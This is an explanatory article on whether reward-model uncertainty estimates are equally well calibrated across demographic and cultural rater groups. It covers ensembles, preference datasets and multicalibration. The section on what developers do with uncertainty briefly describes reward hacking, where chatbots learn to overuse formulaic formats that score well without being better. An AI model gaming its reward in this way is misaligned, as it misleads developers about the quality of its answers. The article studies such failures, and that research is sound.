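# Calibration gaps in reward-model uncertainty across demographic and cultural groups

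## What a reward model predicts and what its uncertainty is for

A reward model scores AI responses, based on training data of human choices between responses. Developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Some reward models also estimate how uncertain their scores are. A calibration gap exists when these estimates are more accurate for some groups of raters than for others. Raters are the people whose choices a dataset records, and a group is a set of raters who share a recorded attribute such as country, age band, gender or ethnicity. For example, if a model predicts a choice at 80%, and raters in one country make that choice 80% of the time while raters in another make it 60% of the time, the predicted probability is accurate for the first country and too high for the second.

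### From pairs of responses to a score

A reward model can be trained using only comparisons between pairs of responses. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the dataset stores the three texts and the choice. The model usually starts as an ordinary language model. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied a pretrained model, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained the whole network to fit the recorded choices.

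The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a rater picks A over B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1.39 gives about 80%, because e^(−1.39) is about 0.25 and 1/1.25 is 0.8. The loss for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. This is the standard objective in *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods. At a predicted 80%, the loss is 0.22 if the rater picked A and 1.61 if the rater picked B. If raters pick A four times in five, the average loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.39. A wider difference would reduce the total loss on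 the four A choices by less than it increased the loss on the one B choice. Given enough similar pairs, training therefore moves the prediction towards the observed frequency.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, and as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The formula also has no term for the rater. A pooled model, trained on all raters' choices with no information about who made each one, gives a response the same score regardless of who reads it.

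### Three numbers that all go by "uncertainty"

The choice probability is the 80% above. Any reward model trained this way yields one, and it forecasts how often raters will pick A.

The spread of a score estimate is how much the score could change while still fitting the training data. An ordinary reward model doesn't report this spread. It outputs only a score, which doesn't show whether the response was routine or bizarre. The models in *RewardUQ* output a score and an uncertainty figure, which together give an upper and a lower bound. Pairing the upper bound for response A with the lower bound for response B gives the highest probability that A is chosen over B, and the reverse pairing gives the lowest. If A scores 1.39 and B scores 0, the estimated probability is 80%. With a margin of 0.5 on each score, the difference could be anywhere from 0.39 to 2.39, and the probability anywhere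 from 60% to 92%. This estimate is much less certain than an 80% with bounds of 78% and 82%.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the answer a person will actually give, at a stated success rate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that produces such intervals. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot against a reward model.) Their model outputs a series of quantiles for the reward and uses the median as the score. They then apply conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to build prediction sets with a chosen coverage. Using held-out responses with known rewards, they find how many neighbouring slices between quantiles an interval must include to contain the stated share of rewards. The interval's width reflects both lack of data and scatter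 in the answers, so it measures something different from the spread of a score.

### Why the model might predict 50%

Gleave and Irving give the usual definitions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the answers themselves, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

If several models all fit the training data, the total variance of a yes-or-no prediction is the sum of an epistemic part, which is the variance of the predicted probability p across the models, and an aleatoric part, which is the average of p(1 − p). If all the models predict 50% for some pair, they don't disagree, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric. More choices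 on similar pairs would help in the second case and do very little in the first.

Even a purely aleatoric 50% is ambiguous, and this ambiguity is the more troublesome one for groups. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* with a Van Gogh night scene. In one population, half the viewers find the painting peaceful and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In another, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. The correct forecast is 50/50 for both populations, but knowing who is looking would greatly improve it for the divided population and wouldn't help for the torn one. Pooling two equal, fully decided camps therefore loses one bit of information per choice, while pooling undecided people loses none. Li and colleagues also show that a label such as a demographic group recovers only part of the loss, since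 people with the same label can hold different beliefs. Their models predict distributions of answers rather than reward scores, but the argument carries over because the Bradley–Terry loss is also computed from individual choices, with no record of how sure each person was.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the score difference. A pair that splits raters into two opposed groups therefore looks like a pair of equally good responses. One remedy is to give each response a mean reward and a variance. But pairwise choices can't determine both, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with extra labels marking whether each response clears a low and a high bar for quality. Without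 these labels or something similar, the absolute size of the variance can't be interpreted.

Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric thus depends on the model's inputs. For a pooled model, a consistent difference in taste between two groups is noise that more pooled data will not remove. Adding the rater's group to the input makes some of that noise predictable.

### How ensembles and dropout produce a figure

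The commonest way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a simple recipe:

1. Take one pretrained language model and make five copies, each with a new scoring layer.
2. Train all five on the same choices with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed changes the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.
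3. Score the new response with all five.
4. Use the average as the score and the variation around it as the uncertainty.

Gleave and Irving also varied the data by training each ensemble member on a random half of the choices, with each choice counted twice. Versions that need less compute share one language model across members and train only small scoring heads or adapters on top.

Two invented responses show what comes out.

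| Response | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 1.20, 1.50, 1.40, 1.60, 1.25 | 1.39 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Unfamiliar kind | 3.00, 0.20, 1.90, −0.40, 2.25 | 1.39 | 1.43 | −0.40 | 0.36 |

A single reward model might score both at 1.39. The ensemble separates them.

The free constant in the Bradley–Terry formula can make ensemble members' scores differ even when their preferences don't. Two members may agree on every comparison and still score a response at 1 and 4, because one adds 3 to every score for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, estimate uncertainty for the pair instead of using single-response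 scores.

Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar uncertainty estimate from one model. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. The Monte Carlo version leaves it on and passes the same prompt and response through the network many times. Different units are off on each pass, so the scores vary, and their mean and standard deviation are used as they are in an ensemble. The advantage, according to the *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is that the training procedure needs no change. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) applies the method to the last layer of a reward network, alongside an ensemble built from different seeds.

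In 2022 Gleave and Irving tested how well disagreement within an ensemble of reward models tracks actual error. They trained the ensembles on labels drawn from another model, so they knew the true choice probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, even though their models' choice probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on real human choices. A model can therefore be right about overall frequencies and still give a poor indication of where it is wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble members copied from one pretrained model are too alike. *RewardUQ* compares four newer methods and finds no overall winner; model size and starting point mattered more than the method. Calibration error stayed below 0.1 for the two models examined in detail. But that result covers a whole benchmark, with no breakdown by rater, and the models were trained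 on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from AI feedback.

Small ensembles also give noisy estimates of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the relative error of a variance estimated from five members at about 71%. The estimate for a single response is therefore weak evidence, and any claim about a group has to rest on an average over many responses.

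### What developers do with the uncertainty

One use of uncertainty is to penalise doubtful rewards. A chatbot trained hard against a reward model tends to find responses that score well without being any better, which is called reward hacking. Coste and colleagues tried two cautious rules, which use either the lowest score in the ensemble or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two columns of the table apply these rules, and the unfamiliar response falls well behind. Hahami and colleagues derive both rules, along with the plain mean, from a single formula with a parameter that sets the degree of pessimism.

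Coste and colleagues found that, when a system picked the best of many sampled answers, either rule prevented the decline in quality that comes from optimizing a flawed score too far. However, they used a larger reward model as the "true" judge and simulated human disagreement by flipping a random quarter of its labels. This resembles careless raters much more than groups with different values. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Ensembles helped, but chatbots still learned to overuse formulaic answer formats because every reward model in the ensemble scored them highly.

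Some penalties also account for disagreement among raters. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards both where models disagree and where annotators disagree. Its experiments use grid worlds and simulated robot tasks with synthetic annotators. A chatbot trained with the same rule would presumably learn least about the topics people dispute most.

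Deferral means sending uncertain cases to another judge. Xu and colleagues send uncertain pairs to a slower, stronger language model and use the reward model for the rest, which worked better than sending the same number of pairs chosen at random. They route on epistemic uncertainty alone, reasoning that another judge may add little where people truly disagree. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which studies cyberbullying classifiers rather than reward models, recommends using the model's confidence to decide which comments go to human moderators, and the predicted distribution of labels to describe how divided raters are. It also reports that calibration does little to identify which individual comments will divide raters.

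Uncertainty can also help choose which new pairs to send to raters, with priority given to those on which the model is most uncertain. Gleave and Irving used several such strategies to choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of over 90,000, and none did significantly better than random selection. They conjecture that this is partly because strategies based on total uncertainty favor pairs on which human answers are close to evenly split, and labeling those pairs adds little to the model's training.

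### Who gets the warning

These uses all assume that uncertainty rises where the model's predictions are unreliable. A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system serves. If uncertainty rises on responses where such a group's preferences differ from the model's prediction, the penalty restrains the chatbot, a person reviews the hard cases, and the next round of data collection partly fills the gap. If uncertainty stays low, none of that happens, and the collection budget goes to people whose preferences the model already predicts well. Whether uncertainty fails in this way is an empirical question, and good average calibration across all raters doesn't settle it, because a small group has little effect on the average.

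Checking a reward model's uncertainty requires three tests, each run separately for each group. Calibration means that the model's stated probabilities match how often the group's raters make each choice. Coverage means that its prediction sets or intervals contain the group's actual answers at the stated rate. Flagging means that high uncertainty marks the cases where the model's prediction for the group should not be relied on. A model can pass one test and fail another. For example, if the two responses in each pair are in random order, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated for every group but can't flag any unreliable predictions.

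## Preference and safety datasets that record who the raters are

To run these tests for a group, a researcher needs each rater's answers kept separate, along with some facts about the rater. Much preference data lacks both. For example, Anthropic's HH dataset holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters but doesn't link the choices to the people who made them (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). A few public datasets do link each choice to a rater.

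### Choices and scores for chatbot responses

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey on topics including age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. They then held six conversations, writing the prompts themselves: two on anything they liked, two on something tied to their values, and two on something that people in their community or country would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface stored as a score from 1 to 100. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn. The dataset contains 68,371 scored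 responses.

Scores can easily be converted into the choices a Bradley–Terry reward model needs by treating the higher-scoring response within each turn as the preferred one. The conversion also removes differences in how raters use the scale. Raj (2026) notes in *PEBS*, a study of rater-specific calibration, that some people bunch their scores together while others spread them out, so a 70 from one person needn't mean the same as a 70 from another.

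PRISM recruited all its participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. For the UK and the US, Prolific could supply samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, with 300 people each according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised fine-tuning. The remaining 900 or so people were spread across 33 separate country studies, an average of 27 each. Kirk and colleagues set the quotas so that each world region had a similar share, and balanced men and women where they could. They report that the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

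Community Alignment is larger, and 66% of it is in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues collected it in two waves in 2025 from 3,603 raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 choices. On each turn a rater saw four responses and picked one. Raters wrote some of the opening prompts, and the others came from a fixed list that professional translators put into each language. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset records country, age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation.

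The dataset's raters came from a data-labelling company, not from the nationally representative YouGov survey of 15,000 people that the same paper reports. In India, 69% of the raters are men and 74% are under 35. Zhang and colleagues ran the second wave to find people the first had missed, then selected a subset of 2,215 raters whose age, gender and ethnicity come within 10 percentage points of the target in every country. Some groups are very small even in the full dataset. About 39 of the 505 French raters are 55 or older, and about 2 of the 703 Brazilians are Indigenous.

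### Judgments of safety

In the remaining datasets, raters judged harm instead of choosing the reply they preferred. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters read each conversation and answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single yes made a rater's overall rating "unsafe".

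DICES-990 contains 990 conversations rated by 173 people, 93 in India and 80 in the US. Each person rated only some of the conversations, so each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings. Besides country, the data include gender, age band and education, according to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses them. The original paper also reports counts by race. DICES-350 is a separate dataset with only US raters, each of whom judged all 350 conversations.

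Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 people who rated DICES-350 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Counts from before and after show that this removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. The rule about identical labels would also drop someone who sincerely found every conversation safe, so cleaning can change the mix of opinions in a group as well as its size. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that telling sincere disagreement from careless rating needs more work.

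For DIVE, a dataset about image generators, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) recruited raters on Prolific to fill 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After attention checks, 637 people remained. They scored 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the resulting image on two five-point scales, one for how harmful they found the pair and one for how harmful they thought others would find it. Each person saw about 50 pairs, so each pair has about 32 responses, or roughly one per group. That is enough to compare women with men on a single image, but comparing two of the 30 groups, such as Black women aged 18–27 and White men aged 44 or over, requires pooling many images.

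The DIVE paper gives two totals, 35,164 and 31,980 responses. The smaller roughly matches 637 people rating 50 pairs each, and the larger presumably includes raters who failed the attention checks, whom the dataset keeps. Rastogi and colleagues favoured pairs on which earlier safety annotations were evenly split, so a calibration error measured on these contested cases may not generalise to routine ones.

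PluriHarms (2026) is another collection of harm ratings with a stable identifier for each rater. Raj used it alongside PRISM to fit a separate correction for how each rater uses the scale.

| Dataset | Raters | Judgments | Form of answer | Raters per item | Attributes | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 68,371 | Score from 1 to 100 | 1 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, countries of birth and residence, others | About 27 per country study outside the UK and US, on average |
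| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | Choice of one response from four | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics | About 39 French raters aged 55 or over; about 2 Indigenous Brazilians |
| DICES-990 | 173 | 72,104 | Yes, no or unsure on 24 safety questions | 60–70 | Country, gender, age, race, education | 11 Black raters |
| DICES-350 | 104 after checks | 36,400 | Yes, no or unsure on 16 safety questions | 104 | Race, gender, age | 13 multiracial raters |
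| DIVE | 637 after checks | 31,980 | Two harm scores on a five-point scale | About 32 | Gender, age, ethnicity | About 21 per combination of all three |

The kind of answer raters give limits which models a dataset can test. Researchers can use PRISM and Community Alignment to check a reward model's choice probabilities directly. A reward model doesn't output the probability that someone will call a reply unsafe, so a calibration result on DICES normally concerns a model trained to predict safety ratings. The same is true of DIVE, where the model must also handle images.

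### Own prompts and shared items

In PRISM, only the person who writes a prompt judges the responses to it, so a group's results depend partly on what its members like to talk about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and looked for links between topics and personal attributes. With conversation type held constant, 11% of the links they tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

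Suppose a reward model predicts choices well on travel advice and badly on abortion, and Americans ask about abortion more often. Its calibration error would be higher for Americans than for everyone else, even if it made the same mistakes for anyone who asked the same thing. The responses also depend on the rater. After the first turn, both come from the model that the participant scored highest, and they are more alike than the first-turn responses. Zhang and colleagues used only first turns in their experiments on PRISM, which keeps raters' earlier scores from affecting the responses but doesn't correct for differences in what raters ask about.

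Different groups do raise many of the same topics. Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of small neighbourhoods of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One neighbourhood, of prompts about whether God exists, had 7 religious and 7 irreligious participants. PRISM therefore allows some comparisons between groups on similar prompts, and statistical adjustment can account for part of the remaining difference in topics.

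DICES-350 needs no such adjustment, because every group judged the same 350 conversations. If a model predicts a 40% chance of "unsafe" for some of them, and 40% of White raters but 60% of Black raters call them unsafe, the difference can't come from the conversations. Each group's frequency of "unsafe" ratings can also be measured for a single conversation, but only roughly. If the 23 Black raters split about evenly, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. In PRISM, only one person judges each prompt, so frequencies have to be averaged over many different prompts.

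A 50% prediction is ambiguous because raters can split evenly when two groups disagree with each other or when each group is itself evenly divided. With 104 people judging one conversation, a researcher can see which of these happened.

Shared items also have drawbacks. Such items are few, and raters are judging somebody else's conversation. Zhang and colleagues note that people in their YouGov survey may apply different criteria to prompts they didn't write. The DICES conversations all began as attempts to get undesirable responses from a chatbot, which most users aren't trying to do.

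Community Alignment has both kinds of prompt, but its shared prompts are mild. Zhang and colleagues generated them with a language model told to avoid politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights. The prompts are mostly about topics like travel, writing help and career advice, where groups may differ less. Italian raters read Italian and Brazilian raters read Portuguese, so comparing the two countries on one prompt also compares two translations. The cleanest cross-country comparison is probably between Americans and the Indian raters who worked in English.

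Even identical prompts reveal little about how raters differ if the responses are too similar. Zhang and colleagues collected sets of four responses to everyday prompts, first sampling each response independently, as is usual. Averaged over 21 models, only 15% of these sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked for four responses with diverse values in a single request, and they used this method to build Community Alignment. PRISM's responses were sampled independently. A religious rater and a secular rater who must choose between two secular answers may well agree, and a reward model could then look equally well calibrated for both because they were never offered a choice that would have divided them.

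### Holding out ratings, raters or countries

A fair test uses data the model hasn't trained on, and the way the researcher splits the data determines which kind of deployment the test simulates.

The simplest test holds out individual ratings. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) sets aside 20% of each of its datasets and keeps the mix of labels the same in both parts. It doesn't keep each rater's judgments together, so the same rater can appear in both training and testing. This imitates a system that keeps serving the people who gave it feedback. It is the right test for Raj's correction, which uses some of a person's scores to learn how they use the scale and then predicts the others.

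However, when several raters label the same items, splitting the ratings at random makes the test too easy. If a DICES-990 conversation has 70 ratings and 14 go into the test set, the other 56 stay in the training data. A model can then do well by memorising how raters responded to that conversation, and its calibration on a new one could be much worse. Testing on new conversations requires holding out whole conversations, whether or not raters are also held out.

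Holding out raters puts all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set. Raj did this for the reward model underlying his correction, training on 1,113 PRISM participants and testing on another 278. This split simulates new users who resemble the existing ones, which is the normal situation for a chatbot already on the market. But it leaves few test participants from small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the participants would have about 6 people among the 278.

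Holding out a country simulates a launch in a place that has supplied no feedback. In PRISM, the country's neighbours usually stay in the training data, which makes the test easier unless the researcher removes the whole region. Removing Italy from Community Alignment also removes nearly all the Italian text, so a poor result might come from the language rather than from Italian preferences. DICES-990 covers only two countries, so the researcher has to train on one and test on the other.

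An underrepresented group usually has some training data but too little, and none of these splits quite reproduces that. A researcher can reproduce it by removing most of a large group's raters from the training data. Community Alignment, for example, has 1,192 Indian raters. Keeping 50 of them in the training data and testing on several hundred others would make the group scarce in training but large enough in testing to measure well. Natural data rarely allows this, because a group with few raters has few in both the training and test sets.

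### What a country label misses

Testing by country makes sense to the extent that people within a country have similar preferences, and the YouGov survey gives some reason to doubt that they do. In each of five countries, 3,000 people chose among responses written to reflect opposing values, such as secular and traditional ones. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within every country. The two main value dimensions accounted for no significant variation between countries on the everyday prompts they used. A reward model could therefore be well calibrated for all five countries and still be badly wrong about religious people in each one.

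A rater's country can also mean either where they were born or where they live. PRISM records both, and Kirk and colleagues used region of birth in their topic analysis, so someone who left Kenya as a small child would count under Africa.

Ethnicity is even harder to compare across borders. Community Alignment's categories are colour or race in Brazil, Indo-Aryan or Dravidian in India, and immigrant or non-immigrant in France, where official figures on ethnicity are scarce. The published counts for DICES-990 include 93 raters in India but only 53 Asian raters overall, so at least 40 of those in India must be listed under another heading, probably "multiracial", which has 66. A calibration error calculated for "Asian raters" would leave out a large part of the Indian sample.

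Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic labels as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, and Parappan and Henao call sociocultural groups proxies for values. On this view, a calibration gap between two groups reflects underlying differences in experience or values, and its size depends on how closely the group labels track those differences.

### Who never signs up

Some people don't appear under any demographic label because they never became raters. PRISM recruited only English speakers, through Prolific, whose workers outside the UK and US are concentrated in Europe and North America. Community Alignment covers five languages, but its instructions were in English, and raters had to explain their choices in English so that auditors could check them. This excluded people who speak only Italian, for example. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software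 that they needed live help by video call.

Education was the hardest attribute to balance. Half of the French raters have at least some graduate study, and 48% still do in the balanced French subset, which Zhang and colleagues matched only on age, gender and ethnicity. They aimed to match each country's generative AI users rather than its whole population. That is the right target for judging who is underrepresented among the people a system serves, but no such figures existed for ethnicity, so they used national statistics.

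Reweighting can't fix this kind of absence, because it can only give more weight to the older French raters who got through the video call. It seems likely that the people who sign up have tastes closer to those of the majority of raters than their absent neighbours do, though the data can't confirm this. If so, the calibration gaps that researchers measure on these datasets will be smaller than the real ones.

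## Calibration within a group

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, write the condition for calibration within a group as

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

for every group a and every score s that occurs in it. For a reward model, S is the predicted probability that a rater picks the first of two responses, Y is 1 if the rater does pick it, and A is the rater's group. Without A, the formula defines ordinary calibration, which is what researchers usually check. For example, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrects the probabilities of open preference models by sorting them into bins and replacing each one with the observed frequency in its bin. The match with observed choices improved, but each bin mixed all the raters together. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compare the calibration of five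 kinds of reward model on control tasks, also without groups.

Group calibration implies a weaker property, sufficiency, which requires only that a given prediction correspond to the same observed frequency in every group. Suppose that whenever a model predicts an 80% chance of a choice, raters in every group make that choice 70% of the time. The model is equally overconfident for every group, so a developer can correct it by relabelling 80% as 70%. If the frequency is 75% in one group and 50% in another, no single relabelling works for both. A group's calibration error can therefore be shared by all groups, specific to that group, or a mix of the two.

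### Four measures of the error

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts from the response that the model favours. The confidence is the predicted probability of that response, and the accuracy is how often raters pick it. A researcher sorts a group's pairs into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the group's total. If 60 of a group's 100 pairs have a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 55%, and the other 40 have a confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75%, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 percentage points. This figure doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. It also misses errors that cancel within a bin, and it tends to come out too high in small groups.

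The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. If p is the predicted probability of the first response and y is 1 when the rater picks it and 0 otherwise, then

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports both alongside ECE because they are strictly proper, meaning that the expected score is best only when the prediction equals the true probability. A constant prediction of 50%, which can appear calibrated, gets a poor Brier score if raters mostly agree.

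Both scores depend on how divided the raters are as well as on calibration, which makes them hard to compare between groups. A calibrated forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and a calibrated forecast of 50% has one of 0.25. The model will therefore score worse on a group that often splits evenly than on one that mostly agrees, even if it is perfectly calibrated for both. Log loss is also sensitive to confident errors. A prediction of 99% that turns out wrong adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, so a few careless raters can have a large effect on a small group's average.

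The calibration slope comes from a logistic regression of the group's choices on the model's predictions. In a Bradley–Terry model the log odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores, so the regression is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × (r(A) − r(B))

where P is the probability that a rater in the group picks A. The slope b is the factor by which the score differences should be multiplied to fit the group's choices. At b = 1 and a = 0 they already fit. At b = 0.5, a score difference of 1.39, which the model treats as 80%, corresponds to only 67%.

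Zhou and Biyik's version of the Bradley–Terry formula includes the same kind of factor, which measures how consistently a rater follows their own preferences. A low slope may mean that the group's raters choose less consistently than others, or that they care about something the model leaves out. The slope can also hide errors that offset each other. A model that is overconfident about religion and underconfident about travel may have an overall slope of 1.

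The intercept a provides little information about preferences. If the order of the two responses is random, raters in every group pick the first one about half the time, whatever their tastes. The model's predictions also average one half, because swapping the responses turns a prediction of 80% into 20%. The two averages match even for a group whose preferences the model gets exactly backwards. An intercept far from zero would mostly suggest that raters favour whichever response they see first. Some datasets store each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, which a researcher must shuffle before fitting a slope, because otherwise every outcome is 1.

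### A calibrated average and a miscalibrated minority

Suppose a pooled model gives one response an 80% chance of being chosen. The majority group makes up 90% of raters, and 84% of its members choose the response. The minority group makes up the other 10%, and 44% of its members choose it. Across all raters, the frequency is 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 44% = 80%, as predicted.

| | Majority | Minority | All raters |
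|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Observed | 84% | 44% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 4 points | 36 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.136 | 0.376 | 0.160 |
| Best Brier score for a single forecast | 0.134 | 0.246 | 0.160 |
| Log loss | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Calibration slope | 1.2 | −0.17 | 1 |

The log odds of 80%, 84% and 44% are 1.39, 1.66 and −0.24. Showing the same two responses in the opposite order gives a mirror-image point, so the fitted line passes through zero and its slope is the ratio of the log odds. The slope is about 1.2 for the majority (1.66/1.39) and about −0.17 for the minority (−0.24/1.39). The model is slightly underconfident for the majority. For the minority, it favours the wrong response, and its log loss is worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50%.

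A common way to fix overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score difference by one positive number. This can move the 80% prediction anywhere between 50% and 100%, so the best it can do for the minority is 50%. That reduces the minority's error from 36 points to 6, but the model then favors neither response. The same change would raise the majority's error to 34 points. Correcting the bins on pooled data, as in *How Humans Help LLMs*, would change nothing here because the pooled frequency is already 80%.

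The two errors have opposite signs and cancel when weighted by group size, since 0.9 × 4 equals 0.1 × 36. If a group makes up 2% of raters, an opposite error of 1 point among everyone else would cancel an error of 49 points in that group. Good pooled calibration is therefore weakest as evidence of good calibration within the smallest groups. Raj similarly argues that pooling fits an average rater who may not match any real individual.

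Something similar happens in real data, though with agreement rather than calibration. *AltRA-Test* (2026) applies a statistical test of whether a language model's judgments agree with people's well enough for it to stand in for a human annotator. On DICES-350, four models passed when the human panels came from the whole pool of raters. Only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Two of the others failed only among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, so the result shows that pooling can hide a difference but not that the difference is large.

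### Calibration for many overlapping groups

Checking a few broad groups can also miss errors. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that each rater will choose a particular response, and the raters include equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. If 90% of the younger women and older men choose it, and 50% of the older women and younger men do, the rate is 70% among women, men, younger raters and older raters. The model is calibrated for each broad group but off by 20 percentage points for every combination of age and gender.

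Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration to deal with this problem. A multicalibrated model is calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, for every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups, such as those defined by every combination of up to four recorded attributes. Their motivating example is a lender that predicts that everyone in a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The prediction is calibrated for the community as a whole, but members who are likely to repay still can't borrow.

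Their algorithm corrects one group at a time:

1. Start with a prediction of 50% for every case. Later versions start from an existing model's predictions.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bins.
3. For each group and bin, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency, skipping any bin that holds very few of the group's cases.
4. If they differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every prediction in that group and bin.
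5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every remaining comparison is within the tolerance. Then replace the predictions in each bin with their average.

The repetition is necessary because groups overlap. Raising the predictions for women also raises some predictions for older raters, so the older group may then need its own correction. The process must end because each correction reduces the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount.

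Checking the same data repeatedly risks fitting noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting what the algorithm learns from the data. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a group and bin, and receives a noisy estimate of the real frequency only if that average is clearly wrong.

The number of labelled cases that guarantees success grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups raises it slightly. But reducing the smallest group's share from 10% to 1% raises this bound about 32-fold, and halving the tolerance raises it about 45-fold. These are worst-case figures, and a real dataset may need far fewer cases.

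In theory, multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the squared error need not exceed that of the best model in a comparison set by more than six times the tolerance. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) describes the main drawback as a more complex model, since each correction adds another rule. The method in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) saves these rules in a list and applies them in order to new cases. A separate correction isn't always worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark results in which ordinary calibration methods produced better multicalibration than setting aside some of the data for that correction.

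The algorithm can only correct groups it can identify from the input, which is the bigger obstacle for reward models. A pooled model can be multicalibrated over kinds of prompt, such as questions about religion, but it makes the same prediction for every rater of a given pair. If the true frequencies are 84% for the majority and 44% for the minority, that prediction is wrong for at least one group. Errors on different pairs could still cancel by chance and make both groups look calibrated.

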